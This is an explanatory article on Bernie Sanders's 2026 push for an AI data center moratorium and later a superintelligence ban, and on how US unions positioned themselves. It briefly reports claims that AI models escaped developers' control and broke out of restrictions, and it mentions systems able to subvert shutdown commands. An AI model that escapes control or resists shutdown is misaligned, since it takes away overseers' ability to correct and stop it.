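# Bernie Sanders, US union leaders and the call to pause AI, April 2026

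## The April 2026 press conference and what was asked for

On 16 April 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders and the leaders of six labor organizations held a press conference on Capitol Hill about artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs. Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, has twice run for president on a program of workers' rights. He wants Congress to stop construction of AI data centers, the large computer sites the AI industry depends on, until the law protects workers and the public. Most of the union leaders asked for rules on how employers use AI and did not endorse a halt to construction.

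By then, several heads of AI companies had themselves predicted large job losses. Shapero cited two of these predictions in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, a report for The Hill. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, had warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had suggested in February 2026 that AI could replace all white-collar work in 18 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, expected a milder effect. Data centers had also become unpopular, mostly over electricity bills and the environment. When Sanders introduced his bill in March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), counted more than 100 local communities that had stopped data center projects by law and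 12 states with statewide proposals.

An AI data center is a site full of computers that companies use to train AI models (build them from data) or to run them for customers at scale. Sanders's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), also covers any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts whose equipment can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cool its hardware with liquid, even if no one there works on AI. A moratorium is a legal halt, usually until some condition is met. Displacement means losing a job because a machine or program now does the work, and a safety net is the income, work or services that a government guarantees to people who lose their jobs. A union federation is a body of member unions that lobbies on their behalf, while the unions themselves generally bargain with employers.

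### The speakers

The American Federation of Teachers published an account of the event afterwards. In it the AFT named seven speakers:

- Bernie Sanders, who opened the event.
- Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. It has 65 member unions and nearly 15 million workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026).
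- Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), which represents car workers and also has members at universities.
- Randi Weingarten, president of the AFT, a union of teachers and other school staff.
- Becky Pringle, president of the National Education Association (NEA), the larger of the two national teachers' unions.
- Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, which represents 55,000 flight attendants at 20 airlines, according to Columbia SIPA's profile *Sara Nelson*.
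- Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses. Its executive director put the membership at nearly 225,000 in testimony to the Senate, Castillo (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*.

Nobody on the AFT's list came from a construction union, though a building halt would put construction workers out of work first.

The speakers stood at a lectern with a sign that read "AI MUST BENEFIT WORKERS", according to a Detroit News report that ran in the Miami Herald as *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*. Sanders told reporters that AI could wipe out jobs in transportation and manufacturing, as well as in engineering, accounting and law. He granted that the technology has some good uses, but complained that nobody in government was planning for the people it would throw out of work and that a few very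 rich men were making the decisions. Fain compared the promises made for AI with those made for NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. The Detroit News also noted that Microsoft and Stellantis, Chrysler's parent company, announced a five-year AI partnership the same day.

Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous" and urged workers to win protections in their contracts while Congress drew up national ones. Weingarten wanted the national rules first, asking why unions should have to fight contract by contract over a change that affects the whole country. Pringle criticized the first lady, Melania Trump, who had recently appeared beside a humanoid robot at a White House education event and suggested that such a machine could one day teach. Nelson came closest to Sanders's position, at least in tone, saying "we're not going to take one step forward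 until regulation is in place." In the passage the AFT quoted, she did not specify what would have to stop. The labor leaders' main message fell well short of asking Congress to stop the building. The AFT summed it up as a demand for a seat at the table, since AI is already here and change is coming either way.

### A data center moratorium or a pause on AI?

Press accounts differ on what Sanders was asking for. In *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins wrote that the union leaders and Sanders together renewed his call for a pause on AI development until there were ample safety nets for displaced workers. Wilkins relied on Axios for the event, but Axios had reported a narrower demand. *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* said Sanders was bringing labor leaders together to press Congress for a moratorium on AI data centers while policymakers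 assessed their impact. Shapero likewise described him as pushing for a moratorium on data center construction. Unions with a stake in the event gave similar accounts. The AFT wrote that he opened it by calling for a moratorium on data centers. UAW Region 8, a regional branch of Fain's union, told its members in *Senator Bernie Sanders Recognizes UAW Member Daughter at Press Conference* (2026) that the bill would stop construction of new data centers until there were safeguards for workers and communities.

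Sanders also posted a video of the press conference. In the passages that TechRadar quoted in *Bernie Sanders unites labor leaders in huge push for AI protections*, he talks about which jobs will go and which billionaires want them gone, but he doesn't ask for a pause on AI development. TechRadar's own summary does mention a pause, under a headline about a halt to data center construction. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, an opinion piece published with Fox News on the day of the press conference, Sanders wrote that his bill would stop companies from building new AI data centers anywhere in the country "until strong safeguards are enacted". So in April he asked for a data center moratorium, and Wilkins's version is wrong about the measure he called for.

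The mistake is understandable, because Sanders's own side had described the bill in much the same way. In March, Sanders's office announced it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". National Nurses United told nurses in an April fact sheet, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), that the bill would pause AI development "by placing a moratorium on new data centers". Neutral reporters mostly described only the effect on data centers. In the Associated Press's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, Daly (2026) mentioned only a pause on new data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) probably came nearest to the intention when it described the bill as an attempt to link data centers, the visible part of AI, with the technology itself. Sanders had made that link in late December 2025, in remarks quoted by the radio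 station WCBM, when he said that he wanted to slow AI down and that "one way to do it would probably be a moratorium on data centers."

The construction halt was therefore meant to slow the AI industry. Wilkins's "ample safety nets" are only part of what Sanders wanted first. The bill's conditions cover job losses and the sharing of AI wealth, but also safety reviews of AI products, household electricity bills and the environment.

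The distinction between the two demands matters because a data center moratorium might not stop AI development. Under the moratorium, nobody could build a new site or upgrade an old one, but existing sites could keep running, and companies could go on training and selling models on the computers they already have. An AI development pause would directly bar companies from making more powerful models, however many data centers they owned.

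The moratorium and the development pause Sanders later proposed would also end on different terms. His bill would lift the moratorium only after Congress had passed laws that included policies to prevent displacement. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the pause would end once a new federal regulator had working rules for safe and secure AI. That condition does not include job protection. On paper, the April demand is therefore better for a worker who fears displacement, even though it is narrower, because building could not resume without protection for workers. It is worse for an electrician who was counting on a data center contract. Neither demand would directly affect AI that is already on the market, so a hospital could still buy software to automate its staffing during a moratorium or a development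 pause.

### From the first call to December 2026

Sanders later took up the wider demand, for reasons that had little to do with jobs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported that AI models had escaped their control, and researchers used AI to create new viruses. Sanders (2026) cited both in an August letter to the heads of the three companies. He reminded them that each company had promised to stop or delay its work if the risks exceeded what its safeguards could handle, and he told them to "pause AI development". Axios reported in *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) that OpenAI had slowed the release of its newest model the week before.

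In September he added a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that could easily be modified to do so, or any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A pause in AI development was not among his proposals in the spring. Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* listed his AI proposals that season as a data center moratorium, cooperation with China on AI safety and protection for displaced workers. People who know his later proposals will tend to read a pause into the April event.

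The main events, in order:

- 16 December 2025: Sanders called for a moratorium on data center construction, likely the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. More than 200 advocacy groups sent Congress a letter with the same request that month, as a Guardian report recounted that Sanders's office reposted as *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.
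- 25 March 2026: Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act.
- 12 April 2026: Sanders joined Sara Nelson and Mayor Zohran Mamdani in New York at a rally for Union Now, a fund for union organizing. The speech is in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers Remarks With Senator Bernie Sanders* (2026).
- 16 April 2026: Sanders and the union leaders held the Capitol Hill press conference.
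- 1 June 2026: Sanders argued in an op-ed that the public should own half of the big AI companies. He presented a plan for public ownership on 17 June, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Press Releases* page.
- 10 August 2026: Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and asked them to pause AI development.
- 3 September 2026: Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. No prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before, Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).
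- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar introduced the bill.
- 3 November 2026: In the midterm elections voters passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers, by the count of Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.
- 17 November 2026: House Democrats, whose party had just won both chambers of Congress, urged passage of the data center moratorium bill at a press conference outside the Capitol, as reported in Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026).
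- 1 December 2026: Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and asked for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

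## Sanders's case: stop building until workers are protected

Sanders gave his reasons for a data center moratorium in two opinion pieces in April 2026. The Fox News piece is mainly about work. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, in the Wall Street Journal, covers a much wider range of subjects, from teenagers' AI companions to human extinction. Across the two, he argues that the owners of AI mean to replace workers, that Congress has no plan for the consequences, and that halting construction would give the country time to make one.

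### The argument

Sanders bases his account of the owners' intentions largely on their own statements. OpenAI's charter describes its mission as building "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Amodei has called AI "a general labor substitute for humans", rather than a substitute for particular jobs. Sanders adds that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, is trying to raise $100 billion to buy factories and automate them, and that Elon Musk wants Tesla to build a million robots a year.

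OpenAI's charter is stronger evidence than Amodei's remark, because the charter states an aim while the remark is closer to a forecast. Sanders's bill also lists Amodei among the industry leaders who have warned about AI. But the argument doesn't depend on bad intentions. A company that can get the same work done for far less money will want to do so, and its competitors will have to follow. Sanders says, without giving a source, that companies could save 80 to 90% of labor costs, and he points out that robots don't need health care or form unions.

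The remark about unions deserves more weight than Sanders gives it, because it is probably the best reason to protect workers before building data centers. Workers can bargain because employers need them. Once a company can run a warehouse without its staff, a strike costs it very little, and the staff can no longer win terms they could have won a few years earlier. Sanders also worries about Social Security and Medicare, the federal programs that pay for pensions and older people's health care. Both depend on contributions from workers and employers, so mass job losses would cut their income just as more people needed help.

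Sanders blames Congress's inaction on money. He wrote in the Journal that the AI industry had already spent more than $185 million to make sure the government did nothing. He cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and only 5% thought the people leading its development represented their interests. He had made the same complaint on CNN in December 2025. Reader Supported News' *Bernie Sanders and AOC Want to Pump the Brakes on AI Development* quotes him as saying that Congress had not had "one serious word of discussion" about how people would pay the rent if there were no jobs.

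Sanders says a moratorium would give time to make AI safe, protect privacy and democracy, and make sure the gains reach the general population. In its March announcement, his office said the bill would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

The moratorium would also create leverage over the companies, which Sanders talks about less. They can keep building now if Congress does nothing, but under the moratorium their sites would stay unbuilt until Congress passed a new law. The industry, which has spent heavily to keep Congress from acting, would then need legislation at least as badly as the unions do, though it might simply lobby for repeal.

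Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat and an ally of Sanders, rejects the idea that Congress has to halt construction first. The two appeared together at Stanford University in February 2026. According to *‘Slow this thing down’*, an account of the evening, Sanders wanted a moratorium to "slow down the revolution and protect workers", while Khanna preferred to "steer" AI and let data centers grow under rules on renewable energy and water use. Both men want conditions on the industry, but they disagree about whether Congress would impose them while construction continues. Sanders doubts it would, mainly because of the industry's spending.

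In an interview for The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act*, Sanders worried that AI would repeat the effects of trade agreements that made corporations richer and left manufacturing towns poor. He did not try to protect particular industries or kinds of worker, and he isn't asking for a guarantee that AI will never cost anyone a job. His position is more moderate than a literal reading of his bill would suggest.

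### What the data center bill would do

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act is 13 pages long, and quotations from industry leaders and scientists fill nearly half of it. Some are predictions about jobs or warnings of catastrophe, and others are calls for a pause, several of them conditional. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei said they would support slowing down if other countries did the same. The bill's last section, a ban on exports of AI hardware, partly addresses that condition.

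**The definition.** An AI data center, in the U.S. Senate text, means everything fixed in place at a site, from the buildings down to the server racks, under one owner's control. Adjacent or connected sites under the same control count as one. The site must also meet one of two tests:

- It develops or runs AI models "at scale". No minimum size applies.
- It exceeds 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes, and has either liquid cooling or dense racks (server cabinets that can take 20 kilowatts or more).

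AI chips use a lot of power in a small space and run hot, so dense racks and liquid cooling are signs that a building suits AI work. The second test would cover a large site even if its owner denied that it was for AI or hadn't yet found a tenant. It would also cover some other sites, as three hypothetical examples show.

- A bank runs a customer-service chatbot from a 3-megawatt site in Ohio. The site is far too small for the second test. Under the first, everything turns on whether a chatbot for one bank's customers is AI "at scale". If the bank has millions of customers, it probably is.
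- A film archive in Nevada keeps backup copies on a 30-megawatt site, with fans for cooling and racks that take 8 kilowatts each. It runs no AI. The site is large but has neither dense racks nor liquid cooling, so the archive could go on expanding it.
- A public weather service is halfway through building a 25-megawatt supercomputer with liquid cooling. It will forecast storms by conventional physics, with no AI at all. The site meets the second test anyway, and work would have to stop. The bill has no exemption for governments, universities or hospitals.

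Ownership also affects whether buildings reach the 20-megawatt threshold. Two adjacent 12-megawatt buildings would count as one 24-megawatt site if one company controlled both. If two unrelated companies owned them, each building would fall below the threshold, and only the "at scale" test could bring them under the moratorium.

From the day the bill became law, the construction or upgrading of these sites could not "commence or proceed". The word "proceed" extends the ban to projects already under way. The bill makes no exception for them and offers no compensation. Reader Supported News reported that nearly 3,000 data centers were under construction or planned and 4,000 were in operation, although not all of them would meet the bill's definition.

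**The conditions.** Congress would have to pass one or more laws that ensure three sets of things:

- *Safety.* The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release. They must be "safe and effective", the standard that American law applies to new medicines, and must not threaten working families' well-being, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity.
- *Workers and wealth.* The economic gains of AI and robotics benefit workers. The laws must include policies to prevent displacement and must share the wealth of the AI companies with the American people. Sanders's June plan for public ownership, set out in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, is one way to do the latter.
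- *The sites themselves.* Any data center that goes up afterwards must not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or take government subsidies. The communities it affects must have the power to reject it. It must also create union jobs, with prevailing wages (the going rate for a trade in the area), registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which are contracts that set terms for all the workers on a construction project before it starts.

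The last of these conditions is an offer to construction workers: union contracts once the halt is over.

To lift the moratorium under its own terms, a law would have to meet every condition and include a provision that "expressly terminates" the moratorium. Without the requirement for that provision, a developer could argue in court that some later AI law had met the conditions, and start building. The requirement leaves the decision to Congress. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. The conditions state Sanders's terms, but workers could not enforce them.

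**Reports and enforcement.** The Secretary of Energy would publish a report every quarter on each AI data center, including its water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages, and temporary and permanent jobs. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines or prison terms. Each report must also certify that the site has used no federal, state or local subsidy. That certification would be false for any site that already has a subsidy, and the bill has no clause covering such sites.

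**The export ban.** The Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage to any country without comparable laws, if the buyer meant to use them in an AI data center or to train or run AI at scale. The ban would stop a server bound for an AI data center in France, but not an office laptop. It also covers reexport, which means shipping the goods from one foreign country to another.

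When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, Sanders's office presented the export ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build an AI that "destroys the planet". The ban would begin on the day of enactment, before the United States had passed the required laws itself, and probably no other country would qualify that day either. American chip makers would then have few customers for new AI hardware at home or abroad, so they too would have a strong interest in a law that ended the moratorium.

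### Terms the bill leaves undefined

The bill doesn't define "artificial intelligence" or "at scale", and the sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, repeats "at scale" without explaining it. As the Ohio bank shows, this leaves unclear how small a facility the moratorium would cover. A regulator could apply it to a company's server room or only to the giant campuses that Sanders describes in his speeches.

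"Upgrading" has no definition either, and this may be the more important gap. An owner can greatly increase a site's computing power without new construction by replacing old chips with faster ones. The definition of a data center includes its server racks, so adding a rack looks like an upgrade, but it is less clear whether swapping the chips inside a rack or replacing a failed part counts. It is also unclear how the bill treats conversions. If the Nevada archive installed liquid cooling, its site would not be an AI data center until the work was finished. Its lawyers could argue that it was upgrading an ordinary data center, which the bill permits, while officials could argue that it was constructing a new AI data center.

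The labor condition is the vaguest part of the bill. Policies "to prevent job displacement" could mean a ban on AI layoffs, a tax on automation, or a retraining program of the kind Congress has passed many times. On the strictest reading, the moratorium would never end, since no law can ensure that a technology displaces nobody, but Sanders's comments to The New Republic suggest he doesn't intend that. Congress would decide what the condition means when it voted to end the moratorium, so the strength of the protection would depend on who held the majority then.

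Sanders has also promised more than the bill requires. In the Fox News piece, he said the safeguards would mean, among other things, a shorter working week without loss of pay, guaranteed housing and health care, and guardrails for children who use AI. The bill mentions none of these.

### How the demand widened

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, which has the same terms, on 24 June 2026 with nine cosponsors. Her office described it a little differently. Sanders's office had warned in March about AI products that threatened "the future of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) ends the same sentence with "long-term economic and social stability" and omits the line about an AI that destroys the planet. She still spoke of "existential harm" to society. The change may mean little, but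 Sanders was about to move in the opposite direction.

In his letter of 10 August, Sanders told Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta that the time had come to act on their companies' own safety promises. He did not mention jobs. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta had said it would stop development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk that the company could not reduce. OpenAI had said the same year that it would halt further development at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place.

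Each company's pledge depends on its own thresholds or procedures, and Sanders did not show that any of the three had crossed its own line. He pointed to the escaped models, the new viruses and a remark by the head of the CIA that AI models are "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He had a stronger case on OpenAI than he made. Stanciuc (2026), in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, reported that OpenAI had delayed its new model, Astra, because its own tests could not rule out critical capabilities for cyberattacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

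Stanciuc also noted that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had petitioned Washington to help pace AI development internationally, on the grounds that no company could risk slowing down alone, which was roughly what Sanders had just asked three companies to do. Sanders asked for a pause that was "international in scope" in another piece for Fox News, *Yes, we must hit the pause button on AI*, on 1 September. He wanted President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to negotiate one when they met in Washington later that month, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had negotiated nuclear arms control. The piece still began with jobs, privacy and electricity prices, but its case for a pause rested on the companies' loss of control. The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* (2026) pointed out that he had not said how long the pause should last or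 what would end it.

Two days later he and Casar answered the second question, at least for the United States, by announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They released only a summary at first and introduced the bill itself on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's terms in more detail.

The pause would cover systems whose training took 10^25 or more calculations. A chip that performs 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 800 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about a month. The pause would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

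The definition of superintelligence changed between the two versions. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September included AI that only matched human performance, while the bill, as Stan describes it, covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The change matters because the earlier wording came close to covering AI already on sale. On the day of the announcement, Axios reported, OpenAI's president said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. The second part of the definition, on disempowering humanity, stayed much the same, with "destruction" added.

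The sponsors were also unclear about less powerful systems with dangerous abilities. In its 3 September release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders included systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban. In the summary, the new agency would instead supervise the removal of that ability, which implies that the model could be kept once it was fixed. In November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected more broadly that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has some force against the September release, in which the sponsors described existing models breaking out of their restrictions and then proposed to ban systems with such abilities. It has less force against the bill's definition, because a model that escapes a test is still far from being able to overpower humanity.

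A vague definition is riskier here than in the data center bill because of the penalties. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the forced dissolution of a business. The department would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. The United States would seek agreements with other countries and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

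By September, others were also calling for a pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) placed the bill among calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced AI. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. The only members of Congress Cappelletti named as its authors were Sanders and Casar.

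The data center bill has more sponsors, nearly all of them in the House. At the end of August, the tracking service LegiScan listed 15 sponsors for the House version, H.R. 9442, all Democrats. The House had referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by then. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 4214, alone. In August it was still in the Commerce Committee, and another tracker, PolicySoup, showed support only from independents.

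Sanders's wider demand added to his first one, and the two bills would overlap. If Congress passed both, the Department of Artificial Intelligence could carry out part of the product review that the data center bill requires. But the pause on advanced models has no conditions about jobs, so it could end while the construction halt continued. The data center bill also calls for approval of AI products in general, while the charters apply only to companies that build or sell the most heavily trained systems. Smaller models that change people's jobs would fall below that threshold, leaving a gap in the review.

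## Union leaders at the event: rules for AI at work, and who backed the halt

Six labor leaders joined Sanders on 16 April, but only the leaders of the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly supported a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). By June, only the nurses' union had formally endorsed his bill.

### What they want from employers

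The AFL-CIO had set out its demands three weeks before the press conference, at a Workers First AI Summit in Washington on 26 March. The timing was awkward because Sanders had announced his moratorium bill the day before. Bloomberg Law's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) describes a tech industry event held that same week, attended by Trump administration officials and funded by companies including OpenAI and Google.

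Shuler's keynote focused on how managers use AI. *Punching In* (Weykamp, 2026) quoted her demand for rules that would stop employers from watching workers in the bathroom, taking their data without consent, or using machines to discriminate against them. She also said a company should not "fire us by app just because a machine told you to".

Her evidence that workers want such rules came from an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers. About half said their employer already used AI, Broadband Breakfast reported, and 94% thought they should be told if it was monitoring them. Only 7% said their employer had disclosed any such monitoring, though some of the other employers may have had none to disclose. The federation was campaigning on the issue when it ran the survey. Disclosure is still a sensible first request, because workers can't bargain over a system they don't know about.

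Accounts of the survey differ. In National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*, 95% of respondents said AI should not be used for hiring, firing or setting pay. In Broadband Breakfast's version, the same 95% wanted a human to make those decisions. Suppose a warehouse uses software to rank its staff and then lays off the bottom tenth. A law based on the first version would forbid the ranking, while one based on the second would allow it as long as a manager signed the list, and a busy manager may sign whatever the software produces.

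The unions also want a say before AI reaches the workplace. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of principles published in October 2025, the AFL-CIO asked for worker input from research and development onward, as well as at the bargaining table. Early input matters because an employer that has paid for a system and reorganized a department around it is unlikely to give it up. But a say in research is much harder to secure than a say in deployment, because nurses, for example, bargain with their hospital, which usually didn't design the software.

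Fain put more weight on who gets the gains. In April he mentioned his campaign for a 32-hour work week, which, as Axios noted, some AI advocates also think possible. In June he told the UAW's convention that productivity had soared while wages had not kept up. If AI went on being "an accessory to that crime", he said, "it has to be stopped". His call for a halt was therefore conditional. He objected to companies keeping the proceeds, and a company that shared them would presumably satisfy him. Neither he nor Shuler, who also spoke at the convention, offered specific policies or bargaining demands, according to the Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat*.

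### Hospitals and classrooms

The nurses have the most detailed complaints. In its April fact sheet, National Nurses United listed the tasks hospitals are handing to AI: staffing and scheduling, predicting how patients will do, monitoring them remotely, and writing charts and care plans. The union says employers want to "deskill" nursing, which means breaking a skilled job into pieces that cheaper staff can do with software.

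A program might predict a quiet night on a ward and schedule three nurses instead of four. If two patients then get worse, a nurse on the ward will know that the forecast is out of date, but the fourth nurse will be at home. The union wants the judgment of the nurse on the ward to prevail in such a case. It says nurses have already won contracts that bar hospitals from using AI to replace or deskill their clinical judgment, and it wants the same protection in law.

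The fact sheet gives little evidence for its complaints. The union says that attempts to substitute AI for nurses' judgment already pose serious risks to patients, but the fact sheet cites no cases or studies to support this. Its only cited source is a social media post by the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data analytics company, which the union uses to say that Palantir manages 21% of US hospital beds. By the union's count, at least 15 hospital systems use Palantir's software. The 21% figure is the company's claim about its own reach, and assigning beds is very different from deciding on treatment.

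The nurses also object to the data centers. At the April event, Brown called their unchecked growth "a public health crisis, an environmental crisis, and a workers' rights crisis". A halt would directly address the pollution and water use from new sites, but not the software used on hospital wards.

Teachers are less hostile to the technology. Education Week (2026) reported in May that the AFT has pressed states and school districts to train teachers in using AI, and wants secondary students to use it only under a teacher's supervision. Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches history at a New York City high school, told the magazine that supervision matters because students who rely on AI for critical thinking will never learn to do it themselves. Weingarten made a broader point in April, saying that the human being had to be in charge of society, "not a robot, and not a chatbot".

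The American Association of University Professors, an affiliate of the AFT, takes a harder line. It complains that administrators keep signing multimillion-dollar contracts with AI firms whose executives admit they have no defined educational use for the product. It also objects to heavier workloads, theft of intellectual property and errors it considers impossible to fix.

### Why a national law

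Most workers have no union contract, so even a good clause against firing by algorithm would not protect them. This supports Weingarten's objection to fighting contract by contract. Outside construction, only 5.9% of private-sector workers belonged to a union in 2025, according to federal figures cited by Bloomberg Law.

State law could cover them, but the unions expect obstacles there too. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order meant to block states from regulating AI. In March he sent Congress a framework for a national law. Weykamp reported that it covered children's online safety and easier permits for data centers but left out protection against discrimination at work.

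The unions want Congress to act but fear what it might pass. A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. In a letter to Congress printed in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the AFL-CIO, the AFT and other signatories asked for a federal law that would be "a floor, not a ceiling". Suppose Congress required employers to disclose monitoring, and California also required the worker's consent. A federal floor would let Californians keep the right to refuse, but a ceiling would remove it and leave them worse off than if Congress had done nothing.

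The unions' approach is difficult because they are asking for legislation from a government that, by their own account, has been trying to weaken the protections they have. Sanders has the same difficulty, since his moratorium also needs Congress.

### Who endorsed what

Union leaders who appeared with Sanders did not necessarily endorse his bill. "We did not call for the moratorium," Weingarten told reporters in May, according to Bloomberg Law. "We are calling for protections and safeguards." She said the AFT was deferring to the AFL-CIO for now.

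Her own affiliate, the AAUP, did endorse the bill and said it was joining the nurses in resisting reckless use of AI. Todd Wolfson, its president, called the unchecked expansion of data centers a democratic crisis as well as an environmental one, because it concentrates control over knowledge in a few companies.

The flight attendants' union's position on the bill is less clear. Nelson told Bloomberg Law that "we got to slow down and have some regulation in place", mainly to keep employers from using AI to monitor or displace workers. Her union had not formally endorsed the bill as of that June report. But in August, Arria (2026) listed it among the bill's backers in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, an article for the news site Truthout. The union may have signed on over the summer, or Arria may have counted Nelson's support for a slowdown as support for the bill.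 Bloomberg Law explicitly distinguished the two, so its report is the better guide to the union's position in June.

Neither article lists the UAW or the NEA among the endorsers. This is only weak evidence about the two unions' formal positions, because Arria's list was not meant to be complete. Still, if the NEA, the country's largest teachers' union, had backed a halt, at least one of the reporters would probably have mentioned it.

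| Organization | Leader in April | Position on the data center moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Jamie Brown | Endorsed the bill and asked members of Congress to cosponsor it |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Sara Nelson | Nelson backed a slowdown. No formal endorsement by June (Bloomberg Law), but listed as a backer in August (Arria) |
| AFT | Randi Weingarten | Did not support it in May; deferred to the AFL-CIO |
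| AFL-CIO | Liz Shuler | No endorsement; asked for conditions on data centers instead |
| UAW | Shawn Fain | No endorsement reported |
| NEA | Becky Pringle | No endorsement reported |
| AAUP (AFT affiliate) | Not at the event | Endorsed the bill |

### The AFL-CIO's June resolution

At its June convention in Minneapolis, the AFL-CIO could have decided whether to back a pause. Delegates easily passed a jobs resolution with long passages on AI and data centers, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. The text that the executive council submitted, *Resolution 7* (2026), does not mention a moratorium or a pause.

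The resolution restates the federation's existing principles on AI at work, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection, transparency, and limits on harmful uses. It also commits the AFL-CIO to campaign for worker protections in every state, a stronger safety net, and a requirement that employers bargain over new technology. A separate resolution on health care calls for AI to support professional judgment, not replace it, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. Federation policy therefore includes the nurses' main workplace demand but not the halt.

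The data center passage has the heading "Good Union Jobs and Responsible Data Center Growth". Its terms overlap with the conditions in Sanders's bill more than one might expect, but they are mostly softer:

- **Labor.** Both call for union work on the sites. The resolution goes further in one respect, and asks for union labor in operating and securing data centers and in their supply chains as well.
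- **Utility bills.** Sanders's bill would not allow a new data center to raise consumers' bills at all. The AFL-CIO wants operators to pay their "fair share" of energy and water costs.
- **Subsidies.** Sanders would forbid them. The AFL-CIO would leave them to each state, provided that they come with labor standards and that the state can take the money back if a company breaks its promises.
- **Communities.** Under the bill, a community could reject a data center. Under the resolution, the developer would have to engage with it.

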